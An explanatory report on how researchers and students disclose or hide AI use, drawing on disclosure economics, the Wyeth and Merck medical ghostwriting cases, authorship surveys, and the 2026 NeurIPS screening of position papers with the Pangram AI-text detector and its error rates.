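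About 60% of the students said they used AI, but around 90% said their peers did. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, a 2025 Chicago Booth Review interview, Imas said the median estimate for other students was four to five days a week, while the students' most common answer for themselves was zero to one. He thinks the true share of users is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks through his classes, but he has no record of actual use to check this against.

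The 90% figure may also be too high. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, notes that students tend to overestimate how much their peers drink, and could be doing the same with AI, which they hear about constantly. The question's wording could also inflate the figure. According to the site, students said whether they believed the average student used AI. A student who thought 60% of the campus used it could correctly answer yes, since the typical student would then be a user. The wording doesn't explain the gap in days per week.

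In the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*, the researchers then showed the result to another 98 undergraduates and asked what might explain it. The students mostly mentioned shame and a fear of seeming incompetent. They were explaining other people's answers after learning that a gap existed, so their responses are only indirect evidence of why anyone under-reported.

If students do under-report, the inequality leaves out a reason to hide AI use. Nobody could trace or punish an answer in an anonymous survey, so q and S were zero, and no reader could think less of a particular student. Imas argues that people sometimes don't want to admit a behaviour even to themselves. A journal could therefore promise never to hold AI use against an author and still receive false denials.

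Shame also affects estimates of the disclosure gap, because researchers often compare disclosure rates with anonymous surveys of AI use. If shame leads people to underreport their use in those surveys, the gap is wider than it looks. In a workplace that encourages AI, Imas would instead expect employees to exaggerate their use.

### Why silence is not read as bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to expect people to disclose even when no rule requires it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can either prove it to buyers or say nothing. Buyers who see no proof suspect that the seller has something to hide, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

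Suppose AI wrote 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of five authors' papers, and that readers prefer less AI. Readers know these five figures but not which paper each belongs to. If nobody discloses, readers assume that AI wrote 50% of each paper, the average. The authors at 0% and 25% can improve on that by proving their figures. The average among the three silent authors is now 75%, so the author at 50% discloses. That raises the average for the last two to 87.5%, so the author at 75% discloses too. Only the author whose paper AI wrote entirely stays silent, and readers can work that out.

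Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers could keep quiet but could not lie. If an author who relied entirely on AI can write "I used no AI" as easily as one who used none, readers have no reason to believe either of them, and the honest author gains nothing by saying it. An admission of AI use is easier to believe because few people would invent something that counts against them, so authors who used no AI need verification most.

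Unravelling also stops early if proof takes a lot of effort. Suppose that an author minds keeping and submitting records as much as having readers think that AI wrote another 30% of the paper. The authors at 0% and then 25% still disclose. The author at 50% would lower readers' estimate by only 25 points by disclosing, and so stays silent, as do the two above. Most of the researchers in the Oxford University Press survey kept no records, so they could not prove their figures.

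Finally, unravelling requires readers to be suspicious of silence. In the experiments on AI images, people tended to take a missing label as a sign of authenticity. Readers of journals also have little reason to suspect a particular silent author, because so few AI users disclose and some authors were never asked.

Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, argue that undisclosed AI use creates adverse selection, a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars keep them off the market. Castellacci and colleagues apply this to the committees that hire, promote and fund researchers. A committee that can't tell which papers relied on AI may choose people who are good at using AI over people who are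 good at research.

One objection is that only the quality of the work matters. On this view, computer help is cheating in competitive chess because the game tests the player, but science exists to produce knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues reply that a committee is also predicting what a researcher will do next, and past papers are a poor guide if it doesn't know whether the researcher or the AI did the thinking. This reply is less convincing when the researcher will have the same AI tools in the new job, but it applies to any role that depends on judging whether the AI is right.

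They conclude that voluntary disclosure can't solve the problem, because any harm from disclosing falls on the author while the benefits go to the whole research system. They want disclosure to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. Most journals already require disclosure, but without verification, a mandate mainly adds a penalty that authors have little reason to expect.

### When AI use is banned

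If the rules forbid the AI use, disclosing it means confessing to a violation. The person then loses D and also receives the sanction S, so disclosure is the better choice only when D + S < q(E + S). With D at 1, E at 1.5 and S at 10, the chance of being found out would have to exceed 11 / 11.5, or about 96%. A harsher sanction would raise this threshold further.

Many authors fall between these cases because they don't know whether the rules allow what they did. Let b be the chance that an editor treats an honest disclosure as a violation. The expected loss from disclosing is then D + bS. The table shows how likely discovery must be before an author does better by disclosing. It keeps D and E as before and assumes the author places no value on honesty.

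| Formal sanction (S) | AI use clearly allowed | 10% chance that disclosure brings the sanction | AI use banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 96% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 99.5% |

In the middle column, the figure never falls below 10%, however severe the sanction. Harsher sanctions encourage disclosure only among authors who think hiding AI use is more likely to get them punished than admitting it. Vague rules, such as the unclear threshold at the *European Journal of International Law*, can therefore make severe sanctions less effective.

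Peer reviewers often face an outright ban, partly because giving a chatbot an unpublished manuscript can breach confidentiality. Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review* summarises a survey of about 1,600 academics in 111 countries, in which more than half had used AI while reviewing manuscripts, often against guidance. The summary doesn't give the share who broke an explicit ban. Disclosing AI use would also mean admitting to something many colleagues dislike. In a survey that Mirończuk cites, more than 60% of researchers opposed having AI write a first review report, although 57% accepted using it to assist a human reviewer, for example by answering questions about the manuscript.

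Institutions that ban AI tend to ask for a promise or a denial, but people can secretly break a promise, just as they can leave out a disclosure. The organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, caught reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. Students in courses that forbid AI also have reason to hide their use. One of the Chicago undergraduates thought others were hiding theirs for fear of being caught and possibly expelled.

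An institution can encourage people to disclose AI use by punishing confession less than concealment. If someone who confesses receives a sanction of 1 instead of 10, disclosure becomes the better choice once the chance of being found out passes 17%, down from 96%. But a lighter sanction for confessing also makes it less risky to break the rule. Kale, one of the Chicago researchers, has instead become more permissive in his teaching and gives students explicit instructions on using AI, so that they can describe what they did without admitting to an offence.

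## Undisclosed ghostwriting in medical journals

Medical journals relied on authors' word about who wrote their papers long before chatbots existed. For years, drug companies took advantage of this by paying specialist firms to write articles about their products and then recruiting academics to sign them. Ghostwriting is substantial writing by someone whose role the published work does not disclose. An honorary author is a named author who did too little to qualify as one, and a single paper can have both. Journals, universities and companies responded with rules much like today's AI disclosure mandates, and the results give some idea of what such rules achieve when nobody checks.

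### How DesignWrite produced a paper

The best-documented case involves Wyeth, an American company that sold the menopausal hormone pills Premarin and Prempro. Between 1997 and 2003, a communications firm called DesignWrite produced more than 50 peer-reviewed articles for Wyeth, by the firm's own count, as well as posters, slides and journal supplements. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) reconstructs this work from about 1,500 internal documents. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness for women suing Wyeth, but anyone can now read the documents she quotes.

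DesignWrite and Wyeth's marketing staff began with the messages they wanted doctors to read. The marketing department met monthly to discuss publication strategy, and in 2002 management asked for at least one study a month favourable to the company's hormones. Fugh-Berman's *Ghostwriting 101* published the schedule that DesignWrite had offered Wyeth in 1996 for a typical article.

| Step | Time allowed |
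|---|---|
| DesignWrite writes an outline | 2 weeks |
| Wyeth reviews the outline | 2 weeks |
| DesignWrite writes the first draft | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Wyeth reviews the draft | 2 weeks |
| DesignWrite revises it for Wyeth | 2 to 3 weeks |
| The chosen author reviews the second draft | 2 weeks |
| DesignWrite adds the author's comments | 2 weeks |
| DesignWrite helps submit the paper to a journal | 2 weeks |
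| DesignWrite answers the peer reviewers and resubmits | 2 weeks |

On this schedule, the author first saw a draft after 12 to 17 weeks of work and two rounds of review by Wyeth, and then had two weeks to comment. DesignWrite charged $20,000, and later $25,000, for a review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the authors were paid for signing. They gained a publication, which helps academics win promotion and grants.

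A DesignWrite vice president told Wyeth in a 1999 email that the firm would choose a journal, write the manuscript and then find a well-known expert to "lend his/her name as author". If the journal rejected the paper, DesignWrite would restyle it for another within ten working days.

Some authors contributed more than their names. Sandra Leiblum, whom DesignWrite had invited to co-author a review on menopause and sexuality, asked whether she would be more of an editor than the main writer. A supervisor at the firm had told her that "we become your postdocs!" Leiblum found many factual errors in the outline and refused to sign until the firm had made the many changes she wanted. Another author tried and failed to have the ghostwriter listed as a co-author. DesignWrite generally accepted authors' changes as long as they kept the marketing message. At a meeting in 2002, the team agreed to let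 one author shorten a paper on bone loss provided it still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective way to prevent it.

Wyeth also looked for ways to use the same text twice. When someone asked whether new authors could reuse old papers, Gerald Burr of Wyeth replied that they couldn't simply put another name on a published article, but that "you can plagiarize the way we did when we wrote papers in college". He planned to give the new authors the ghostwriter's original draft, which Wyeth owned, and let them modify it. He attached five such drafts.

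DesignWrite, which worked for the drug's maker, also drafted the replies to peer reviewers that went out under an academic's name. When one reviewer wanted to change a sentence saying that nobody had definitively shown hormones to cause breast cancer, the ghostwriter answered that the change was "not justified".

### What journals and doctors learned

Wyeth told Senator Charles Grassley, who was investigating ghostwriting, that outside experts had written 44 review articles on its Premarin products with "publication support" from DesignWrite. *Ghostwriting in Medical Literature*, a 2010 report by Grassley's Senate Finance Committee staff, examined three of them. The published versions thanked medical writers only for "editorial assistance" or "assistance", and did not disclose that Wyeth had started the articles, paid for them and commented on the drafts. Wyeth replied that the authors had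 contributed to the outline in two cases and from the first draft in the third.

A journal supplement on hormones and breast health disclosed more but still misled its readers. Wyeth paid more than $413,000 for the supplement, the meeting it was based on and its accreditation as continuing education for doctors. A medical magazine sent it to 128,000 physicians. The supplement acknowledged an unrestricted educational grant from Wyeth and described the opinions as the authors' own. It did not mention DesignWrite, which had assigned the speakers their topics, drafted the articles from their slides and received $25,000 per article. The planned messages included the claim that evidence linking hormone therapy to breast cancer was weak. Even a doctor who read the disclosure carefully would not have learned that Wyeth had helped choose the conclusions.

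The articles made claims that large trials contradicted. A 1998 randomized trial in women with heart disease found that hormone therapy did not prevent heart attacks or other cardiovascular events. In 2002, the much larger Women's Health Initiative found that it did not prevent cardiovascular disease in healthy women and raised their risk of stroke and breast cancer, although it reduced fractures. Ghostwritten articles disputed the first trial and cast doubt on the link with cancer. Others promoted hormones for preventing dementia, Parkinson's disease and wrinkles, uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. A company may not advertise a drug for unapproved uses, but the FDA didn't regulate journal articles as advertising.

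An article on progestins, one of the two types of hormone in Prempro, closely matched its plan. At a meeting in June 2000, the planners suggested John Eden, an Australian professor, as the author of an article questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter's instructions included explaining why they might not. The article appeared under Eden's name in the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* in May 2003, after the Women's Health Initiative had reported. It called the epidemiological results inconsistent and, according to PR Watch's *How Wyeth Bought Science that Sells*, claimed there was "no definitive evidence" linking hormone therapy to cancer.

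Fugh-Berman thinks such articles almost certainly led many women to take hormones they didn't medically need, though nobody has measured the effect. Winker, an editor at *PLOS Medicine*, adds in the retrospective *Outing Wyeth and Their Hired Ghosts* that observational studies had also suggested a benefit before the trials, so doctors in the 1990s had other reasons to prescribe hormones. But the ghostwritten papers made experts seem to agree more broadly than they did.

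### How the documents became public

Lawsuits, not the authors' statements, exposed the ghostwriting. More than 14,000 people sued over breast cancer that developed while they were taking Prempro, and their lawyers obtained the documents through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. A confidentiality order at first let Wyeth keep secret anything it chose to label confidential.

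*PLOS Medicine* and *The New York Times* asked the court to lift the secrecy. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas (2009) granted their requests on 24 July 2009, and the documents became public a week later. According to PLOS (2009), the judge found no good cause for secrecy, and a lawyer opposing Wyeth said the company had not tried to show any. PLOS's *Wyeth Ghostwriting Archive* directs readers to a searchable copy at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

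By then some of the articles were a decade old. The search also depended on people whose injuries were serious enough to justify a lawsuit, and on two publishers willing to pay lawyers to unseal what the plaintiffs had found.

### Vioxx and Study 329

Lawsuits exposed similar practices at Merck, whose painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the market in 2004 because of its cardiovascular risks. Ross and colleagues (2008) reviewed about 250 relevant court documents, and their *JAMA* study prompted Grassley to write to Merck. For clinical trials, Merck employees prepared manuscripts, alone or with a publishing company, then recruited academics, who often appeared as first or second author. For reviews, marketing staff planned the papers and hired companies to write them, and the recruited academic was often the only named author. Senate staff examined four Vioxx articles for which Merck had hired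 a writing company and found that two authors accepted $1,500 each and the other two declined payment.

Ross and colleagues also checked what 96 published articles on the drug disclosed. Of the 24 trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only 36 of the 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. This doesn't mean that Merck had a hidden role in the other 36. A writer for the magazine The Rheumatologist searched the same documents and confirmed some cases of ghostwriting. But the only trace of one review's named author was a citation of the author's article in someone else's decade-old grant request to a different company. Court documents can therefore cast suspicion on people who did nothing wrong.

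Litigation documents were also central to the best-known case in psychiatry. In 2001, a child psychiatry journal published Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. The paper presented the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. An employee of Scientific Therapeutics Information, the company that Merck hired for its Vioxx articles, had drafted the paper, which thanked her for editorial assistance. Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data for the *BMJ* in 2015 and found that paroxetine had worked no better than a placebo and had caused more harm, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The journal had not retracted the paper by then.

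### Measuring how common it was

Lawsuits can't show how common ghostwriting was, because lawyers only look where someone has been hurt. Researchers have mostly tried to measure it by asking authors.

*Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* (Flanagin, Carey and colleagues, 1998) reports a confidential survey of corresponding authors for 1,179 articles published in six medical journals in 1996. Of the 809 who replied, 11% described a paper with a ghost author and 19% a paper with an honorary one. *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues, 2011) repeated the survey online for articles from 2008. To encourage honest answers, the researchers did not link replies to particular papers, according to Science News' *Ghost authors remain a chronic problem*.

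Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) identified ghost authors from trial documents, without relying on authors' answers. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, they compared the papers from 44 company-initiated trials with the protocols kept by Danish ethics committees. A protocol is the detailed plan that researchers must submit before a trial starts. The study counted a ghost author if someone who wrote the protocol, analysed the data or wrote the manuscript was not named among the authors, in the study group or in the acknowledgments.

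| Study | Method | Papers | With ghost authors | With honorary authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanagin and colleagues | Postal survey of authors | 809 articles from 1996 | 11% | 19% |
| Wislar and colleagues | Online survey of authors | 630 articles from 2008 | 7.9% | 17.6% |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | Protocols compared with papers | 44 company trials approved in 1994 and 1995 | 75% | not measured |

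The share in the Danish trials rose to 91% when the researchers also counted people who had done enough to be authors but appeared only in the acknowledgments. These rates differ from the surveys' partly because the researchers counted different people. In 31 of the Danish trials, the ghost authors were statisticians. None of the protocols mentioned a medical writer, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how often someone like DesignWrite's staff drafted the text. *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians* (Wager, 2007) notes that the definition follows ICMJE's authorship criteria only loosely. Some omissions may also have been innocent, since about five years usually passed between a protocol's approval and publication, and statisticians change jobs. Still, readers who did not know that the company had analysed its own data lacked important information.

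The studies also covered different kinds of paper. The surveys included editorials and academic research, while a company backed every Danish trial. If one in ten of the 1996 articles reported a company trial, and three quarters of those had a ghost author, these papers alone would produce a rate of 7.5% across all articles, about two thirds of the rate Flanagin and colleagues found. So a survey rate of 11% and a rate of 75% in company trials could both be correct.

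Self-reporting probably lowers the survey rates as well. About three in ten authors did not reply, and Gøtzsche and colleagues suspect that some who did were reluctant to admit to a ghost author. Others may not have thought they had one, since an academic who receives finished tables from a company may never learn the statistician's name, or may think of the analysis as a service. Chicago students seem to have under-reported their AI use even in an anonymous survey, and doctors had more reason than students to protect their reputations.

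Research on honorary authorship shows that the wording of the question also changes the answer. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024), in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, pooled surveys and estimated its prevalence at 18%, 26% or 51%, depending on how the surveys had asked about it. In the social sciences, *And the credit goes to …* reports a survey that asked authors who had done which task on 1,878 papers, and applies ICMJE's authorship criteria to the answers. About 43% of the papers had at least one honorary author and only 3.4% had a ghost author. Social scientists seldom work with a drug company that has a reason to hide its role, but they do have supervisors and colleagues who expect to be named on papers.

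### What the reforms achieved

Ghost authorship in the two medical surveys fell from 11.5% to 7.9%, a statistically significant decline and the best evidence that reform helped. But some of the decline may come from a change in the journals surveyed. The first survey included three smaller journals that published supplements, a favourite outlet for company-sponsored articles. The second replaced them with *The Lancet*, *PLoS Medicine* and *Nature Medicine*, the last of which is a basic-research journal and had the lowest rate of the six. Honorary authorship fell only from 19.3% to 17.6%. In *Honorary and ghost authorship*, an editorial published with the second survey, Baskin and Gross (2011) judged that the problem had not substantially declined.

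Journals' main defence against ghostwriting was a definition of authorship. Under the ICMJE criteria of the time, an author had to contribute substantially to the design, data or analysis, help draft the paper or revise it critically, and approve the final version. These criteria did little to stop Wyeth, because an academic who commented on the outline, edited the second draft and approved the third could claim to meet all of them. A writer who drafted every sentence but had no say in the study or the final version did not qualify as an author, so the journal had no reason to ask for her name in the byline.

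Many journals also asked each author to state what they had contributed, but an author willing to sign a paper he did not write can also falsely state that he drafted it. According to the Senate staff, the 2008 survey found no significant difference in ghost and honorary authorship between journals that required these statements and journals that did not.

The rule that most resembles an AI disclosure mandate requires authors to acknowledge medical writers. By 2009, *JAMA* and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* made authors sign a statement that they had named everyone who contributed, and *PLoS Medicine* required them to declare any professional writer. In 2006, the drug company Wyeth began asking authors to acknowledge its role. Pfizer, which bought Wyeth in 2009, supplied a standard sentence naming the writer, the writer's employer and Pfizer as the funder.

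Acknowledgement of medical writing has become common, but researchers can still find many papers without it. Bernisson (2026), in *A portrait of commissioned literature*, assembled a database of 29,911 papers that companies had commissioned. She found most of them by searching acknowledgements for medical writing, which finds only papers that disclosed it. She traced another 4,784 through other records, mainly lists on the websites of writing and research companies and a few lists released in lawsuits. Only 868 of these (18%) thanked such a company, and 1,609 (34%) listed one among the authors' employers, so at least 48% mentioned no company. Some of the companies also run studies and analyse data, so not every paper without a mention was ghostwritten, and the automatic search for company names may have missed some. Still, the results show that counting disclosures can miss many commissioned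 papers.

Some disclosure forms also failed because they asked the wrong question. *The New England Journal of Medicine*'s form asked whether the author or the author's institution had received money for preparing the manuscript. Wyeth paid DesignWrite, so an author could truthfully answer no. Universities' financial disclosure forms had the same gap, and a database of payments to doctors would have missed these authors for the same reason. *American Family Physician*'s form asked about writing help from communications companies, who paid for it, and whether any company had sponsored the article "directly or indirectly", so an author would have had to lie to hide a ghostwriter.

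Editors could follow up on suspicious answers but seldom did. The editor of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* told a reporter in 2008 that his journal would ideally call authors to ask what their writers had done, but had no routine for doing so. *PLoS Medicine* treated it as a warning sign when someone who was not an author asked about a paper's progress. Another editor told Senate staff that hired science writers had written at least a third of the papers submitted to his specialty journal.

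Universities were slower than journals to act. Of ten leading medical schools that Grassley asked in 2009, six explicitly banned ghostwriting. A wider survey by Lacasse and Leo, cited by his staff, found explicit bans at only ten of the 50 top academic medical centers. The schools Grassley asked relied on staff to report themselves or on colleagues to complain, and seven of them told him that they had received no allegation since 2004. Wyeth alone had commissioned dozens of ghostwritten articles in the preceding years, so the lack of complaints is a poor measure of how often staff took part. Nobody appears to have compared ghostwriting before and after a ban.

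The ISMPP (2010), a society for people who work on medical publications, objected that the Senate staff had judged the industry on events that predated its current ethical standards. The objection is fair for the Wyeth papers, most of which date from before 2004. It applies less easily to Bernisson's findings, although her database goes back to 1972 and she doesn't report how the share of papers without an acknowledgement changed over time.

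### What happened to the authors

The academics who signed ghostwritten papers seem to have suffered few consequences. The Senate staff describe three university investigations.

In 2008, an outside author complained that a UCSF academic had plagiarised his work. Investigators found that a medical writer had copied the text and that an industry representative had given the finished paper to the academic, who made minimal changes and signed it. The academic took his name off the article. The university did not punish him for plagiarism because he had not known about the copying.

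Washington University in St. Louis investigated a professor whose paper did not mention an industry-paid writer. It concluded that he had edited the draft extensively and that the opinions were his own, but told him that the omission broke the spirit of its policy. The University of Washington similarly found that one of its academics had contributed enough to count as an author. Both universities later explicitly banned ghostwriting.

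Even with the documents public, people disagreed about who had written what. In 2009, a federal appeals court listed the Eden article among those Wyeth had commissioned from ghostwriters and described a technical writing company as its true author. The following year, the journal's publisher told Eden that it had investigated and did not believe the article was ghostwritten. Eden had edited the draft, and there was no agreed point at which editing someone else's draft becomes writing it. Journals face the same difficulty when an author rewrites a chatbot's text.

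Gøtzsche argued in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* that ghostwriting is scientific misconduct and that institutions should treat it as such. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* went further and argued that an academic who takes credit for someone else's article commits fraud, and that injured patients could bring a class action under American racketeering law. Fugh-Berman notes that several authors defended their part in the articles, and she suspects that the practice had become so common that many doctors thought it normal.

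### In defence of medical writers

Professional medical writers distinguish between hidden and acknowledged help, and many of the critics accept the distinction. Virginia Barbour, the chief editor of *PLoS Medicine*, gave the court a statement supporting the journal's request to unseal the Wyeth documents. She said that writers paid by drug companies may have a legitimate role if the paper acknowledges them. A clinician may run a good trial but write slowly or badly, and patients gain nothing if the results go unpublished. The European Medical Writers Association asks for papers to name both the writer and whoever paid, so that readers can see how the paper was produced and judge the conflict of interest.

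Bernisson objects that an acknowledgment describes only the writing. A drug company may also have chosen the topic, the message, the journal and the academic, and a line thanking a medical writer discloses none of these choices. The Wyeth supplement supports her objection because it named its sponsor but still misrepresented who had shaped the articles. She also points out that publishers sell writing services themselves. InScience Communications, the company named most often in the acknowledgments she examined, belongs to Springer Nature, whose journals published at least 119 of the papers it helped write.

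Both positions can be right about different papers. Naming the writer is enough when the investigators decided what to say and needed help writing it. When a sponsor decided what to say, its role matters more than the writer's, so the Senate staff asked for a detailed description of the company's contribution.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ghostwriting and undisclosed AI use both let a named person take credit for text they didn't write, and journals have only the author's word about either. But it mattered more that readers of the ghostwritten articles didn't know Wyeth had chosen the messages to sell its pills. Doctors who knew that would have read the articles differently. A chatbot that smooths a paragraph about bone density has no such interest in the outcome. The uses authors do disclose suggest that most undisclosed AI use is probably harmless in this way, which is a good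 reason to punish it less severely than hiding a sponsor.

AI could still make hidden sponsorship easier. DesignWrite needed three or four months and $20,000 to prepare a review for its author. A company's marketing staff can now draft one with a chatbot in an afternoon, without hiring a firm, and send it to a friendly academic. If that academic wrote "AI was used to improve the language", the statement could be true and readers would still not know about the company, just as the phrase "editorial assistance" concealed Wyeth's role.

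Ghostwriting also usually leaves more evidence than undisclosed AI use. Wyeth's articles involved marketing managers, writers and academics who had to keep each other informed, so they left contracts, invoices and drafts. Grassley could ask for these records when he wrote to DesignWrite for the Senate Finance Committee (2008). Gøtzsche and colleagues cite evidence that some writers erased a file's history before submitting it, but it is hard to remove every trace when so many people are involved. An author working alone with a chatbot exchanges no contracts and may be the only person who knows. Using AI to draft an introduction is also unlikely to lead to a patient injury lawsuit in which a lawyer would have reason to ask for the chat history.

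The plagiarism case at UCSF more closely resembles the ordinary risk of AI. The academic trusted a fluent draft, changed little and signed it without noticing that the writer had copied someone else's work. Authors who sign a chatbot's draft with invented references make the same mistake. UCSF accepted ignorance as an excuse, but most AI rules now hold authors responsible for everything in the paper, including text they did not write. An invented reference is also easier to prove than a hidden writer, because readers can check it without access to private records.

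## Checking the text for signs of AI

Lawyers exposed Wyeth's ghostwriters by demanding the company's records. An editor who doubts an author's statement about AI usually can't demand records and starts with the text. In 2026, two large machine-learning conferences rejected hundreds of papers after checking texts against promises that authors or reviewers had made about AI use. One used a commercial detector, and the other used hidden marker phrases, which gave much stronger evidence but only of a much narrower kind of AI use.

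### How a detector scores a paper

Early detectors mostly looked for predictable prose. Language models tend to choose likely words, so these tools measured perplexity (how surprising each word is, given the words before it) and burstiness (how much that surprise varies across a text). GPTZero, a popular detector, still relies on both, according to Epoch AI, which tested three commercial detectors in June 2026. Pangram instead trained a neural network to tell human from AI writing. The company says it keeps false positives low by repeatedly retraining the network on human texts that are easy to mistake for AI. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the journal *PNAS Nexus* have used Pangram's detector for screening.

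In a post by the chairs of its position paper track, NeurIPS (2026) explains how Pangram scores a paper. The software cuts the paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and gives each window a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain AI-generated text. It flags every window above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged.

A 6,000-word paper, for example, has about 20 windows of 300 words. If 16 of them exceed 0.75, the paper scores 80%. This is the share of windows flagged, which can differ from the share of words AI wrote, because a flagged window counts in full even if a person wrote some of its sentences, and a window at 0.74 adds nothing to the score.

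Pangram's documentation gives the window value a slightly different meaning. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) labels values up to 0.25 as human, up to 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, up to 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted and anything higher as AI. On that reading, the value describes how heavily AI shaped the text, not how sure the software is. An editor could read 0.6 as "probably AI" when the company means "moderately assisted".

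A detector with a higher threshold for flagging text as AI-written wrongly flags fewer human authors but misses more AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas for Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, compared four detectors on 1,992 passages. Pangram made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged between 30% and 78% of the human-written ones. Findings about AI detectors in general may therefore not apply to the one an editor is using.

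### The NeurIPS position papers

Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The chairs of the 2026 position paper track required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. Authors also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed this rule. The chairs reasoned that a reader can't tell whether anyone has checked AI-written prose, so reviewers end up doing the checking.

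The chairs ran Pangram 3.3.2 on the submissions, and 273 of 969 (28.2%) scored 100%. They had expected far fewer, so they also ran it on papers from other years and venues, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers.

| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 (before ChatGPT) | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
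| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |

The FAccT papers from 2022 are the most important comparison because they predate ChatGPT. None scored 50% or higher. But 159 papers are too few to rule out rare errors. A detector that wrongly flags nearly 2% of papers would still flag none in about one such test in twenty.

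The chairs also worried that a 300-word window might score above 0.75 when AI had written only a small part of it. They tried windows of about 100 and 50 words on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written from scratch. The average score was 100% with the default windows, 91% with 100 words and 62% with 50. They chose 100 words, and the share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The smaller windows better protected authors from being wrongly flagged but missed some AI papers. With 100-word windows, three of the ten generated papers scored below 90%, though all stayed above 70%.

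To see which uses of AI Pangram would flag, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 work on it in 12 ways. They classed proofreading and light copy-editing as clearly permitted, and heavy line editing, restructuring and translation as borderline. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses, but it did flag the clearly forbidden ones, such as generating a passage from a one-sentence plan. When a person began a passage and the AI completed it, Pangram never flagged the result if the AI had written 20% or less.

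Ten passages per use is a small test, and a use that triggers flags fairly often could still produce none in it. The risk of wrongly flagging a whole paper is lower, because one or two wrongly flagged windows leave it far below 80%. But the errors may cluster in the same paper, since an author whose style resembles AI prose probably writes that way throughout.

The chairs then set their thresholds, which depended on more than the score.

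| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected without appeal | 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one at this level, or had another paper rejected | 79 |
| Rejected without appeal | 50% or more | Authors declared that they had used no AI, or declared nothing | 22 |
| Asked for evidence or face rejection | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

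In all, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%). For another 123 (12.7%), they asked the authors to show from the version history that they had done the substantive work. Each paper appears only once in the table, so the 77 in the top row are fewer than the 12.7% of submissions that scored 90% or more.

In the third row, the author's statement has a use that most mandates don't give it. An author who declared copy-editing kept a paper that scored 60%, while an author who declared nothing, or denied any use, lost one with the same score. Given why people hide AI use, this is a good reason to disclose, because silence raises the chance of a sanction. But it also leaves the author who truthfully wrote "no AI" most exposed if the detector is wrong, and it rewards anyone who falsely declared light editing.

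About 605 submissions scored 50% or more with the smaller windows, and the chairs acted against 301. If they applied their rule to every paper, the other 300 or so all included a declaration of some AI use. That would be a high rate of disclosure compared with medical journals, although the chairs don't report whether the declarations matched the scores.

The decisions on the 77 papers in the top row are the most open to criticism, because they rested on the score alone and authors ordinarily could not appeal. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) argue that a detector's report alone should never be enough for a sanction. They say an institution should first ask for clarification, then for a structured disclosure, and require stronger evidence at each step. They also write that an accused author can't rebut a bare number such as 0.87, because it is not a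 claim about what happened. The NeurIPS chairs defend their decision by arguing that authors who use AI extensively should keep records and that the research community should not bear the burden of sorting out borderline cases.

### How often the detector is wrong

An independent study tested the same version of Pangram that NeurIPS used. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, gave it 5,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018. Pangram wrongly flagged one, a false-positive rate of 0.02%.

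Pangram's misses were far more common. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, each reduce 4,000 abstracts to key points and expand the points into new prose. They then ran Pangram on 400 of each model's rewrites. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent model from Meta. It missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. Two authors who break the same rule in the same way can therefore have very different odds of being caught, depending on their chatbot or field.

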